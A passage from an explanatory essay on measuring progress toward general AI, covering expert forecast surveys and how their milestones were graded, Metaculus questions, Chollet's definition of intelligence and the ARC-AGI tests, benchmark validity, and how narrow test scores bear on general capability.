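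Her call included 13 candidates. The final list of 32, in AI Impacts' *Concrete AI tasks for forecasting* (2016), words many of them differently. The robots' race moved from rough terrain to city streets. A system now had to recognise a new object after seeing one picture of it instead of about ten. The StarCraft player no longer had to keep to a human-like number of moves per second, but it had to play from a video of the screen. The mathematics task now required a system to think up theorems good enough for top journals, as well as prove them. Each of these changes in wording made a milestone easier or harder to reach.

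Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, report the answers of 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015. About a fifth of those invited took part, and at least 24 people considered each task. Each researcher gave three estimates per task, for example the years by which it had a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of being feasible. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's estimates, averaged the curves, and took the point where the average reached 50 percent:

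$$F(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} F_i(t), \qquad F(t_{50}) = 0.5$$

Here *N* is the number of researchers asked about the task, *F*ᵢ(*t*) is the probability researcher *i* gives that the task will be feasible within *t* years, and *t*₅₀ is the group's forecast.

The same survey can yield different forecasts depending on how the answers are combined. Suppose three researchers give a task a 70, 60 and 20 percent chance of being feasible within ten years. The average is 50 percent, so averaging the probabilities puts the even chance at ten years. But two of the three would put it earlier, so the median of their individual dates is less than ten years away.

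### Forecasts and outcomes

AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2022 and 2023. In 2023, *Through a Glass Darkly*, by the writer Scott Alexander, graded all 32 tasks and compared the results with the median answers from 2016 and 2022. The table shows ten of the tasks, along with the forecasts that Grace and colleagues calculated from the averaged curves.

| Task | 2016 forecast, averaged curves | 2016 forecast, median answer | 2022 forecast, median answer | Met when Alexander graded it in 2023? |
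|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a good high-school history essay | 2026 | 2023 | 2025 | Yes, in 2023 |
| Translate as well as a fluent amateur | 2024 | 2023 | 2027 | No |
| Recognise an object after seeing one picture | 2025 | 2024 | 2027 | No |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2050 | 2051 | 2027 | No |
| Prove theorems fit for top journals | 2059 | 2066 | 2037 | No |
| Beat the best Angry Birds players | 2019 | 2020 | 2024 | No |
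| Beat the best StarCraft 2 players | 2022 | 2020 | 2025 | No |
| Fold laundry like a clothing-store employee | 2022 | 2021–22 | 2027 | No |
| Assemble any LEGO set | 2024 | 2026 | 2027 | No |
| Beat the fastest runners over 5 km | 2028 | 2026 | 2032 | No |

Alexander counted six milestones that came earlier than the 2016 panel's median predictions and six that came later. He found this accuracy astonishing, especially for the school essay, which arrived in exactly the predicted year. The panel looks less accurate when judged by its averaged curves, which put the essay in 2026. Against those curves, at least eight milestones came early and only four were overdue.

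The tasks that AI achieved earlier than forecast were mostly about language and code, such as writing a simple sorting program or answering open-ended questions with the help of the web. The overdue tasks were all games except for folding laundry. *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* likewise concluded in February 2023 that AI had moved faster than expected in text and coding, and slower in games and robotics.

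In Angry Birds, the player fires birds from a slingshot to destroy pigs protected by blocks of wood, ice and stone. Researchers had held a yearly contest for Angry Birds programs since 2012, yet Xue, Pinto and colleagues (2021), in *Phy-Q as a Measure for Physical Reasoning Intelligence*, found that every program they tested performed far below humans. They designed 75 types of level around 15 physical rules, such as rolling a round object into a target or clearing a path first. They also gave the programs help with aiming, so the failures came mostly from poor choices about what to hit. Programs that learned from practice coped with new versions of familiar levels, but struggled with new types of level that needed the same rule. All the programs were much weaker than the general-purpose models of 2026, so these results are weak evidence of what AI can do now.

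The 2022 panel did far worse than the previous one. Nine milestones came earlier than its median forecasts and none came later. The panel had given eight of the nine less than a 10 percent chance of happening that early. Some had already happened when the panel was surveyed. For example, the median researcher in 2022 expected AI to be good enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027, but the program Pluribus had beaten a champion of that tournament in 2019.

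The organisers had kept such tasks in so that the surveys would match. A respondent who saw poker on a list of future milestones might reasonably have assumed that the question was about something harder. But this can't explain all the errors, because Alexander's judges decided that ChatGPT, released about three months after the survey closed, met five more milestones that the researchers had expected to take between four and ten years.

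Alexander suspects that many respondents pick a distance that sounds right, such as six years for something hard but possible, whatever year it is. Between 2016 and 2022 the typical forecast date moved three years later, half the time that had passed. If he is right, the 2016 panel was partly lucky that its usual distances fit what happened. Other surveys give his idea mixed support. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a survey from late 2019, found that several near-term forecasts had moved earlier. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, compared forecasts for 18 tasks with those from the 2016 survey and found that 15 had moved later by the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

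The mathematics forecasts in the table have turned out to be the least accurate. In the preprint of the same paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report that researchers surveyed in October 2023 expected AI to prove publishable theorems in 22 years and to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in 27 years, in 2050. The Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, was proved with AI in November 2026. The survey asked for a solution "without more input from humans", so whether the proof strictly counts depends on how much people contributed, but the forecast was much too cautious either way.

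Experts have also underestimated progress in programming. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best system to solve 14 percent of the hard problems on a coding benchmark in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent on one set of those problems. The set changes over time, so later scores could be lower, but the median forecast still seems to have been years too late.

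### Disputes over whether a milestone was met

Grading these lists takes a lot of judgment. Alexander grades two tasks differently in different tables. In his comparison with the 2016 forecasts, he counts AI as able to transcribe accented speech in a noisy room and to rebuild a filmed scene from a new angle, but in his comparison with the 2022 forecasts, he lists both as unmet.

Part of the difficulty is that the later surveys defined a feasible task as something one of the best-resourced labs could do in less than a year if it chose to. By that definition, AI could reach a milestone without anyone noticing, because no lab had tried. Years of failed entries in the Angry Birds contest don't prove that a leading lab would have failed too. *Scoring forecasts* also had to rely on its author's judgment of what was feasible.

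Vague standards cause similar trouble. One item is a song good enough to reach the US Top 40. A song that good might never chart, and curiosity about a hit by a machine might get a bad one into the Top 40. Something like this happened with a book in 1984, when a publisher brought out *The Policeman's Beard Is Half Constructed*, by a simple program called Racter. The book was mostly odd, disconnected prose, and it attracted interest because a computer had written it. It would still have met a milestone of "first published book by an AI".

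Other disputes concern special-purpose systems. The LEGO task rules out specialised robot hardware, and one of the Atari tasks rules out knowledge of particular games, but the poker and laundry tasks have no such rule. All three of Alexander's judges agreed that Pluribus met the poker milestone, although it was built only to play poker. A machine that only folds clothes could likewise meet the laundry milestone if it was fast enough.

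Several tasks also limit speed or practice. The laundry robot has to fold as quickly and neatly as the median employee. The Go task requires a program to beat the best players after playing only as many games as they have. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, but it had probably played about 100 million games against itself, some 2,000 times as many as Lee had played in his life. Without the limit on practice games, this milestone would count as met in 2016, but Alexander still listed it as unmet in 2023.

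Graders also disagree about StarCraft. Some lists count the milestone as met in 2019, when a DeepMind program beat strong human players, but Alexander counts it as unmet. The difference is probably due to the AI Impacts wording, which requires a program to win at least half of all games against the best players, using only a video of the screen.

Wording can also change the forecasts. The 2016 panel gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people within 45 years. When the question was about automating every occupation, the same odds came at 122 years. Machines that can do every task can presumably do every job, so the two estimates should have been close.

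### The Metaculus question on weakly general AI

Metaculus tried to avoid loose wording and special-purpose systems by making one system pass several tests. Its question, Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), has four requirements:

- The system reliably passes a Turing test of the kind that would have won the silver Loebner Prize, a contest for chatbots.
- It scores at least 90 percent on a robust version of the Winograd test, such as WinoGrande.
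- It scores as well as the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam. It has to work from images of the pages, and its training data may include fewer than ten SAT exams.
- It learns the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explores all 24 rooms, with less than 100 hours of play.

The system also has to be unified, so that it can, for instance, explain how it solved an SAT problem or describe its progress in the game. This requirement is meant to exclude a bundle of separate programs, which Adams and colleagues also worried about. But a developer could still train one large model on SAT problems, Winograd sentences and the game, and the model might pass every test without getting better at anything else.

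Metaculus describes the tests as easy for a typical college-educated person, but this is an overstatement because the SAT test requires a 75th-percentile score, which most students don't reach. Some of the tests have also become outdated faster than others. GPT-4 came within three points of the required Winograd score in 2023. Models that can help prove famous theorems should have no trouble with SAT mathematics, but the training data of a model trained on much of the web probably includes more than ten SAT exams, which would exceed the test's limit, and outsiders can't easily check.

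*On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that the Turing test is the hardest requirement because it is the only one in which people actively try to make the system fail. GPT-4.5's success in Jones and Bergen's five-minute games doesn't establish that this requirement has been met, since the question requires reliable success in the Loebner format.

In February 2025 the median Metaculus forecast was that a system would qualify in 2026. The forecast had moved to April 2027 by September 2025 and to June 2028 by June 2026. Later that summer it moved back to 3 September 2027. The question was still open in October 2026, with about 1,800 forecasters and a middle range from September 2026 to November 2029.

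So the expected date moved about two years later in 16 months, even though AI improved rapidly. The wording is a likely reason. A system has to be "devised, tested, and publicly announced", so even a very capable model doesn't count until someone tests it on an old Atari game and in an outdated chatbot contest, and forecasters are partly predicting whether anyone will do that.

A companion question has stricter criteria. The system has to pass a two-hour Turing test that includes images and sound, answer expert-level questions, solve programming problems like those used in job interviews, and control a robot that assembles a detailed model car from instructions. The median forecast is November 2030. The robot requirement makes this a better test of general ability, because a model that works only with text and images can't pass it.

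### Choosing better milestones

The software engineer Steve Newman tried to write better milestones in 2023, in Second Thoughts' *Toward Better AI Milestones*. He wanted each milestone to be clearly defined, easy to check, and indicative of a real effect on the economy or society. He also wanted it to directly measure the ability people care about, instead of a convenient substitute, and to leave no room for flukes like Racter's book.

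Substitute tests are tempting because they are easy to score. People used chess to test whether computers could reason, but it turned out to need only mechanical search and some rules for judging positions. GPT-4 passed the bar exam while lacking the memory and reliable reasoning that practising law requires. Newman noticed that machines had often beaten expectations on artificial tests like these, while progress on self-driving cars, a real-world task, had repeatedly fallen short of expectations.

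He therefore looked for milestones in real work, such as the share of improvement requests on open-source software projects that an AI could handle. But once AI can handle the easy requests, people will use it to clear them, leaving only those it can't handle. A measure based on open requests would therefore stay near zero however good AI became. David Glazer, a friend of Newman's, suggested counting the closed requests that AI had resolved without help. That would show progress, but it would measure all the AI tools in use together, so it couldn't be used to test a new model.

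Jobs would change in the same way. If AI took over part of an accountant's work, accountants would spend more time on the rest, and "AI can do an accountant's job" would become a harder milestone. A fixed set of old tasks would avoid this, but the answers could leak into training data.

Newman thought that only two of his milestones, doing very well in the Putnam contest and doing the laundry in a stranger's house, met all his criteria. The Putnam is an odd choice by his own standards, because the exam stands in for mathematical research, much as the bar exam stands in for practising law. The laundry milestone is stronger, because the house must be new to both the robot and its developers, and the robot gets only a brief chat with the owner about where things are, which rules out the folding machine on the shop counter.

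In an online roadmap to AGI, updated in November 2026, the author states a preference for motivating goals over exact ones. The roadmap marks nine of its ten games and contests as done, but only two of its ten "physical intelligence" tasks: cutting someone's hair and painting a picture with a brush. None of its six athletic goals, such as beating people at tennis or golf, is marked as done. The loose wording makes some of these goals hard to judge. Copying a new movement after watching a person is still not marked as done, although the Apollo robot learned to toss bags from a single video. The author may not have known about the demonstration, or may want more than seven successful throws.

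### Moving the goalposts

People who follow AI often complain that critics move the goalposts. Newman describes a cycle in which somebody proposes a test that seems to require intelligence, and somebody else writes a program that passes it. Because people understand how the program works, they decide the test never required intelligence and propose a harder one.

The complaint has some merit. Knowing how a program plays chess doesn't make it play worse, and neuroscientists may one day explain how people play without anyone concluding that grandmasters lack intelligence. If having a mechanism disqualifies a machine, no machine can pass. AI researchers had no agreed definition of AGI in 2010, which weakens a similar argument some people make, that those researchers would have called today's models AGI and that the definition changed once the models arrived. One of the clearest definitions from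 that time, Nilsson's criterion that a machine should be able to learn the jobs people do for pay, requires much more than conversation and exam results.

Critics reply that when a machine passes a test, this can show that the test was bad. Legg and Hutter imagined a machine that is good at IQ tests and little else, but a similar program already existed. An undergraduate project in 2003 produced a program of about 960 lines that scored above the human average of 100 on some IQ tests. It wasn't suited to any other job, so it was right to reject the IQ test as a measure of machines.

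Whether a revision is fair depends on the reason for it. Kocijan and colleagues had good evidence for concluding that the Winograd test didn't require common sense, because models' scores fell once other researchers removed the shortcuts. A critic who rejects a test only because a machine has passed it lacks such evidence.

The revision of the Go milestone was also fair. In her March 2016 call, Grace noted that beating a top player in a five-game match would have been a good task until recently. The final list instead required a win after a human amount of practice. That test is harder, but it measures how efficiently a system learns, which is a different skill, and it does not diminish AlphaGo's achievement.

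Developers and critics could avoid many of these arguments by writing down beforehand what reaching a milestone would show and what further evidence would change their minds. For the laundry milestone, they might agree that a robot that succeeds in ten unfamiliar houses should also be able to make the beds there, and then test whether it can.

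## Whether success on narrow tasks shows general capability

Suppose a machine fills in missing words, labels photographs and throws things into boxes as well as people do. Anyone who concludes that it is close to human-level intelligence is arguing roughly as follows:

1. People who can do these three things can usually do much else, such as follow a recipe or learn a new job.
2. The machine can do these three things.
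3. So the machine can probably do much else too.

The conclusion doesn't follow, even though the first premise is true and careful testing can establish the second. The first premise is only about people, and the conclusion would follow only if the same abilities also went together in machines.

### Why abilities go together in people

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) compares general intelligence to physical fitness. If people were tested on running, swimming, sit-ups and throwing basketballs, those who did well on one test would tend to do well on the others, because the tests draw on many of the same physical abilities. A catapult can throw better than all of these people, but it can't do any of the other exercises.

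A machine can have one mental ability without the others that usually accompany it in people. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel gave an example in the comments on Goertzel and Wigmore's *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?* (2011). People who are good at verbal analogies tend to have many other useful abilities, but the programs of the time that solved analogies reasonably well had none of them.

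People find roughly the same tasks easy, so an examiner who has watched a student solve an equation can assume she can add. That assumption is risky with machines. The best models of 2026 can help prove famous theorems but still sometimes miscount the objects in a picture.

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, propose a way to measure this unevenness. Imagine ten tasks, numbered from easiest to hardest. Machine A solves tasks 1 to 5, and machine B solves tasks 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. Both score 50 percent, but A is more predictable, since anyone who knows that it solved task 5 can guess that it will solve task 2. Dhar and colleagues call a machine more general if its successes are less spread out along the scale of difficulty. For a short list of tasks like this one, their formula becomes

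$$\Gamma = \frac{1}{S}, \qquad S^2 = \sum_{h} (h - \bar{h})^2\, \psi(h)$$

Here *h* is the difficulty of a task, ψ(*h*) is how often the machine solves tasks of that difficulty, and *h̄* is the average difficulty of the tasks it solves. Machine A has a generality, Γ, of 0.32 and machine B of 0.16. But a machine that solves all ten tasks has the lowest generality, 0.11, so the formula makes sense only for comparing machines with the same average score.

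### Tricky cognitive synergy

If abilities don't go together in machines, a machine without general ability can get a high score. Goertzel and Wigmore argue that the opposite error is also likely, and that a machine well on its way to general intelligence would get a low score. Their argument has four steps:

1. Human-level intelligence depends on many components that work together, which they call cognitive synergy. Suppose there are ten. A system with all ten has human-level intelligence, one with eight is badly impaired, and one with six can hardly do anything.
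2. For any single task, engineers can build a specialised system that is much simpler than those six components and does the task better. Goertzel and Wigmore call the combination of steps 1 and 2 "tricky cognitive synergy".
3. So on any test of partial progress, a specialised system will beat a partly finished general one.
4. So scores on such tests are a poor guide to how close anyone is to general intelligence.

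Goertzel and Wigmore defend the crucial second step by pointing out that a component that must cooperate with many others has to be more flexible and is therefore harder to build. They found this in their work on OpenCog, a project to build a general AI system from several kinds of memory and learning. They admit that they have proved nothing and that the ten components are only an illustration.

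If this theory is right, a research group shouldn't worry much about a lack of impressive results along the way, because two-thirds of a general intelligence may be as useless as two-thirds of a brain. This makes the theory hard to test. A project that is 70 percent finished and one that will never work would both score poorly, and researchers couldn't use the theory to tell them apart until the last components were in place.

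One reader, Richard Loosemore, suggested looking at how a system acquired its skills, and trusting a coffee-making robot only if it had learned step by step. Goertzel replied that a programmer could build in the finished skill and have the machine reveal it gradually.

The theory does make one testable prediction, which is that an unfinished general system should lose to a specialist on every test. Large language models are a good test case because they are clearly unfinished. They can't reliably load a dishwasher, for example. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI gave six leading models some of its own work tasks, and none met the standard it expects of employees. Yet successive models have improved on many tests at once, and they often beat specialists. Language models solved the Winograd sentences after programs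 with hand-written knowledge had failed, and by late 2026 they led one ranking of robot controllers.

Specialist systems still do best on some tests, such as the simulated door-opening and pouring tasks of October 2026. But the argument depends on their doing best on every test, which now looks false. The weaker claim that some abilities appear only once several components are in place may still be true.

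Goertzel and Wigmore's defenders could reply that language models are unusually broad specialists, not partly finished minds. For this to be more than an excuse, they would have to say in advance what would count as a partly finished mind and which tests it should fail.

### Buying skill

Chollet explains narrow systems' success on tests differently. He says developers can produce skill at almost any task by building in knowledge of it or by supplying enough training data.

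A program can play a video game by looking up moves in a table that lists millions of situations and a good move for each. In a new situation, the program finds the most similar one in the table and makes the move listed for it. With enough entries it can play as well as anyone likes, but no number of entries would teach it anything that helps with another game.

A computer can win at chess without most of the abilities people use to play it, but early AI researchers expected otherwise. Allen Newell, one of the field's founders, noted that chess players use planning, perception and several kinds of learning, and he expected a chess program to need them too.

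This gives Chollet an answer to the complaint that critics change the standard whenever a machine passes a test. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have used general intelligence to learn it. For a chess program, the engineers supplied most of that intelligence. Critics can therefore admire a grandmaster and still consistently reject the program as evidence of machine intelligence. Chollet concludes that skill at a task shows intelligence only if the task is to acquire new skills across a broad range.

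He therefore defines a system's intelligence as the efficiency with which it acquires new skills over a range of tasks. The full definition takes several pages of mathematics, but its core is a ratio:

$$\text{intelligence} \approx \text{average over tasks of } \frac{\text{skill} \times \text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{built-in knowledge} + \text{experience}}$$

Built-in knowledge is what the system already contains about the task before it starts to learn. Experience is the relevant information it receives while practising. Generalisation difficulty is how far the test goes beyond the practice. If every test situation also came up during practice, the difficulty is zero and even a perfect score is no evidence of general capability.

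Suppose two systems learn a new board game equally well, and both start with 20 units of relevant knowledge. The first needs 80 units of experience and the second needs 1,980, so knowledge and experience add up to 100 units for the first and 2,000 for the second. If intelligence is skill divided by that total, the first system is 20 times as intelligent on this task, although a test of their play would show no difference.

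Chollet's definition is incomputable because, like Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence, it relies on the lengths of shortest programs. Unlike Legg and Hutter, Chollet doesn't try to cover every possible environment. He thinks human intelligence is specialised. For example, people are good at finding a short route through a few points on a map but bad at finding the longest one. So he would measure machines on tasks that matter to people, and he presents his definition as a useful one rather than the only correct one.

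### The ARC-AGI tests

Since nobody can calculate the denominator, Chollet designed a test meant to hold it fixed. The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles made of coloured squares on a grid. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of "before" and "after" grids, and the test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In a simple case, each "before" grid might show a box with a gap in one side and a loose red square, and each "after" grid might show the same box with the red square filling the gap.

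Each puzzle has its own rule, so practice on one gives little direct help with the next. The puzzles use no words or symbols. The only prior knowledge needed to solve them is what psychologists call core knowledge, which people seem to have from birth or soon after: that objects hold together and persist, that some things move in pursuit of goals, and the basics of number and geometry.

ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, has the same format but harder puzzles. On average, people solved 66 percent of those they tried.

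ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaces the puzzles with turn-based games that come without instructions. The player must work out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it, then use what they learned on later levels. The score depends on both whether the player finishes and how many actions they take.

ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, tried the games on about 500 members of the public, as it explains in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. People could solve all the games. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who completed it. Because this leaves out anyone who gave up, the baseline is probably better than a typical person would manage.

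The foundation originally used the second-best player as the baseline. It reports in *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* that this made luck too important, because in at least one level an uninformed early choice could prevent a player from finishing in the fewest possible actions.

Leading models scored below 1 percent when ARC-AGI-3 came out in March. The table gives later scores from ARC Prize's *Results*. Where a row covers a family of models, the scores are for the family.

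| Model | Date (2026) | ARC-AGI-1 (%) | ARC-AGI-2 (%) | ARC-AGI-3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 9 July | 97.5 | 92.5 | 7.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 97.5 | 90.4 | 30.2 |
| GPT-6 | 2 September | 98.5 | 95.0 | 99.95 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, updated | 17 October | 94.5 | 78.1 | 5.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | 98.5 | 93.8 | 97.7 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 10 November | 98.5 | 94.2 | 99.1 |
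| GPT-6.2 | 17 November | 98.5 | 95.8 | 100 |

The first row is a reason for caution about inferring general capability from narrow tests. GPT-5.6 scored above 90 percent on two tests of how well a system handles new problems, and below 10 percent on a third test from the same organisation. In October, DeepSeek's model had almost as wide a gap between the first test and the third.

Part of the gap came from the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) says the company was surprised by GPT-5.6 Sol's low scores, because the model had solved long-standing open problems in mathematics. OpenAI changed two settings so that the model kept its earlier reasoning and condensed long histories instead of losing them. With the new settings, Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model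 had got past the first level in the official results.

ARC Prize now reports results under two conditions. Its standard harness is the same for every company and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The other, the "provider adapter", also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves.

| GPT-6 Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |
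| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |

This looks a little like cognitive synergy, since removing one component, the model's memory of its own reasoning, cut its score at low effort from 98 to 17.5 percent. But at maximum effort the model still scored 62.7 percent without that memory, so more reasoning partly made up for the loss. The ten-component example suggests the score would have fallen further.

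Models can still improve under the standard harness. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 81.2 percent, ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra with 70.3 percent. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5 percent with the adapter and 49.8 percent without it. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the standard conditions.

With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understood a game, it usually played about as efficiently as people do. ARC Prize had expected machines to need much more exploration than people, even when they succeeded.

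But the model was much more expensive than people. ARC Prize paid its participants about $13 for each game they tried, plus $5 for each one they completed. The $18,817 spent on the best run would have paid for more than 1,000 attempts by people, even if all of them had succeeded.

Costs on the older tests show how fast this can change. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 was approaching human-level performance on ARC-AGI-1, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*. Its cheaper mode cost $27 a puzzle, while paying a person cost about $5. A year later, the winner of the 2025 contest solved 24 percent of the harder ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at 20 cents each (*ARC Prize 2025*). The contest's winning score rose to 91.25 percent in 2026.

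### Is ARC-AGI itself a narrow task?

Critics can use Chollet's argument against his own test. Solving grid puzzles is also a single, well-defined task, and developers might build a system that does it well without general intelligence, as they did with chess.

The contest entries give this objection some support. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe AlexNot, a program with no neural network. It searches for short programs that turn each "before" grid into its "after", guided by hand-written pattern detectors. It solved 13 percent of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for a small fraction of a cent each. Faisal reports that a neural network with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, reached 36 percent on the public leaderboard. Neither system could hold a conversation, yet both reached scores that had been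 beyond most of the world's best models not long before.

Higher scores still seem to require a more general system. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a contest entry that scored 87 percent on ARC-AGI-2 and 76 percent on ARC-AGI-3 on the public leaderboards. It runs on a compressed version of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a language model not built for puzzles. For ARC-AGI-2, several copies of the model write and test programs, and another copy revises their answers. For ARC-AGI-3, each copy keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable code. Frieder credits the result to many design and training choices, none of them decisive. Much of the skill therefore came from engineering aimed at these tests, though a capable general model did the reasoning.

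Another check is whether ARC scores predict anything else. Dhar and colleagues compared ARC-AGI scores with LMArena, which ranks models by which of two answers people prefer, and found that a model with a higher ARC score was often no more popular. Popularity is a poor standard here because people may prefer an answer for its tone or length. GPT-5.6 Sol is a better example because it solved famous mathematical problems but scored badly on simple games.

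ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* defends the games as a test of handling novelty, ambiguity and planning, which real-world tasks also require. People with these abilities can use them almost anywhere, but it is an open question whether a machine can do the same.

The scores also leave out much of what Chollet's definition says to count. Counting actions measures how much experience a model needed within a game, but not how much its developers had already taught it about similar puzzles. Anyone can play the public games, and by mid-2026 people and programs had submitted nearly a million results. A developer could have trained a model on thousands of similar games. This would raise both the score and the amount of prior training that the definition divides by, but only the score is published. Human players also bring experience, in many cases from years of playing video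 games.

ARC-AGI has a narrow format, but the rules a player has to discover cover a fairly broad range. A high score is good evidence that a system can work out unfamiliar rules in a small, orderly world. It is weaker evidence that the system can do so in kitchens and offices, where the rules change and nothing signals that a task is finished. The test's designers largely agree, having said both before and after the models succeeded that a perfect score would not prove AGI. They plan to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, and it will require new ideas as well as the application of known ones.

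### Why no dataset can stand for everything

A much bigger collection of puzzles wouldn't settle the matter either. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, a 2021 paper by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues, takes its title from a Sesame Street picture book in which Grover visits a museum that supposedly contains everything in the whole wide world. He walks through rooms of oddly sorted objects until he reaches a door marked "Everything Else", which leads outside.

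Raji and colleagues compare benchmarks such as ImageNet and GLUE to this museum. Each is a limited collection that particular people put together for particular reasons, but researchers treat success on it as progress toward seeing or understanding language in general. Adding more tasks wouldn't solve this, because a benchmark would always leave something out. ImageNet's 120 breeds of dog show how arbitrary the contents can be. Raji and colleagues want researchers to use benchmarks for specific claims, and to study systems in other ways too, such as by analysing their errors.

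Success on a few tasks is weaker evidence of general capability than a poll is of public opinion. Pollsters can learn the views of millions of people by asking a thousand because they know who belongs to the population and can choose people at random. Nobody has a list of all possible tasks, and test designers tend to choose ones that are easy to score.

Dhar and colleagues define general capability as a system's average performance over an "environment" of tasks, each with its own probability. This definition doesn't mention intelligence, but it runs into the same problem, because somebody still has to decide which tasks the environment contains. A robot that averages well over handball, badminton and polo, the sports in their example, may be very bad at golf.

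Many benchmarks provide weak support for even modest claims. *Measuring What Matters* (2025), by Andrew Bean and colleagues, examined their construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. For the study, 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Many of the benchmarks were meant to measure something like reasoning or safety but lacked a clear, agreed definition of it. Only 16 percent used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing models. Bean and colleagues recommend that test designers define the ability, then show that their tasks represent it and that unrelated skills don't decide the score.

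A model may score highly on LAMBADA mostly by picking out words that have already appeared, without understanding the story. A high score therefore doesn't show whether the model could handle a much broader task, such as running a shop.

### One system against many specialists

Narrow tests still provide some evidence of general capability. That evidence is much stronger when one machine passes all three tests than when three machines each pass one, as the following example with invented numbers illustrates.

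Suppose a machine with general ability has a 90 percent chance of passing any one of the three tests. A machine without it has a 20 percent chance, perhaps because it finds a shortcut. If one machine takes all three tests, its chances of passing them all are

$$0.9^3 = 0.73 \text{ with general ability}, \qquad 0.2^3 = 0.008 \text{ without it.}$$

A single machine is about 91 times as likely to pass all three tests if it has general ability, so three passes are strong evidence of it. But developers might be allowed to enter a different machine for each test, and try 20 narrow ones on each. If each narrow machine has a 20 percent chance of passing, the chance that at least one of the 20 passes a given test is 1 − 0.8²⁰, or 99 percent, and the chance that all three tests are passed is 97 percent. Three passes are then almost certain even if no machine has general ability, so they are very weak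 evidence of it.

The calculation for one machine assumes that its shortcuts are unrelated. If its developers trained it specifically for all three tests, a machine that passes one is much more likely to pass the others. In the extreme case, a machine without general ability would pass all three 20 percent of the time, and the evidence for general ability would fall from 91:1 to less than 4:1. The tests should therefore be as different from one another as possible, and the developers shouldn't have prepared the machine for any of them.

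The best general models already come fairly close to this. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first in scientific research tasks, building interactive 3D scenes and a preview of a robotics test, and second to Claude Fable 5.2 in physics reasoning and factual knowledge. A collection of separate tricks is unlikely to explain such a range. But OpenAI trains Astra on many kinds of task, and outsiders can't tell how many of them resemble the tests. Some of the model's breadth may come from this wide preparation, which is useful to customers but isn't quite what Chollet means by intelligence.

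By 2019, separate systems had done well on each of the three tests. RoBERTa had come close to people's scores on the Winograd sentences, a combination of neural networks had slightly beaten one trained person on ImageNet, and TossingBot had slightly beaten a group of volunteers at throwing. These results did not show general intelligence. RoBERTa couldn't process images, the image networks couldn't read, and TossingBot couldn't do either the Winograd or the ImageNet test. Combining the three in one machine, with a switch to select the right system for each test, would have added nothing to what they could do.

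The result would be much more interesting if one machine did well on all the tests. Gemini 4 Argon is a possible candidate because it scored 91 percent on ARC-AGI-2, and Google DeepMind used it to teach the Apollo robot, from a single video, to toss bags. If a model like this also matched people at throwing unfamiliar objects, with few practice throws and no special training, the simplest explanation would be that it has abilities all the tests require, such as understanding instructions, recognising objects and learning from mistakes. These abilities should help with many other household jobs, but they would be much weaker evidence that the model could carry out a three-month home renovation.

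Testers could also check directly whether a machine that has passed the three tests is generally capable. They could give it 20 more tasks chosen at random from a long list, such as a list of what people in various occupations do in a normal week. If the machine could do only 86 percent of the tasks on the list, it would have about a 5 percent chance of succeeding at all 20. A perfect result would therefore be good evidence that it can do at least 86 percent of them, but would not show how well it does on tasks missing from the list.

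## Combining many narrow tests into one score

Most people who follow AI would rather see one score for a machine than 50 separate test scores. Psychologists have combined people's test scores for more than a century, and researchers have recently applied these methods to language models.

### How psychologists infer a general factor

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, even seemingly unrelated ones. He proposed that a single ability, general intelligence or *g*, contributes to every score.

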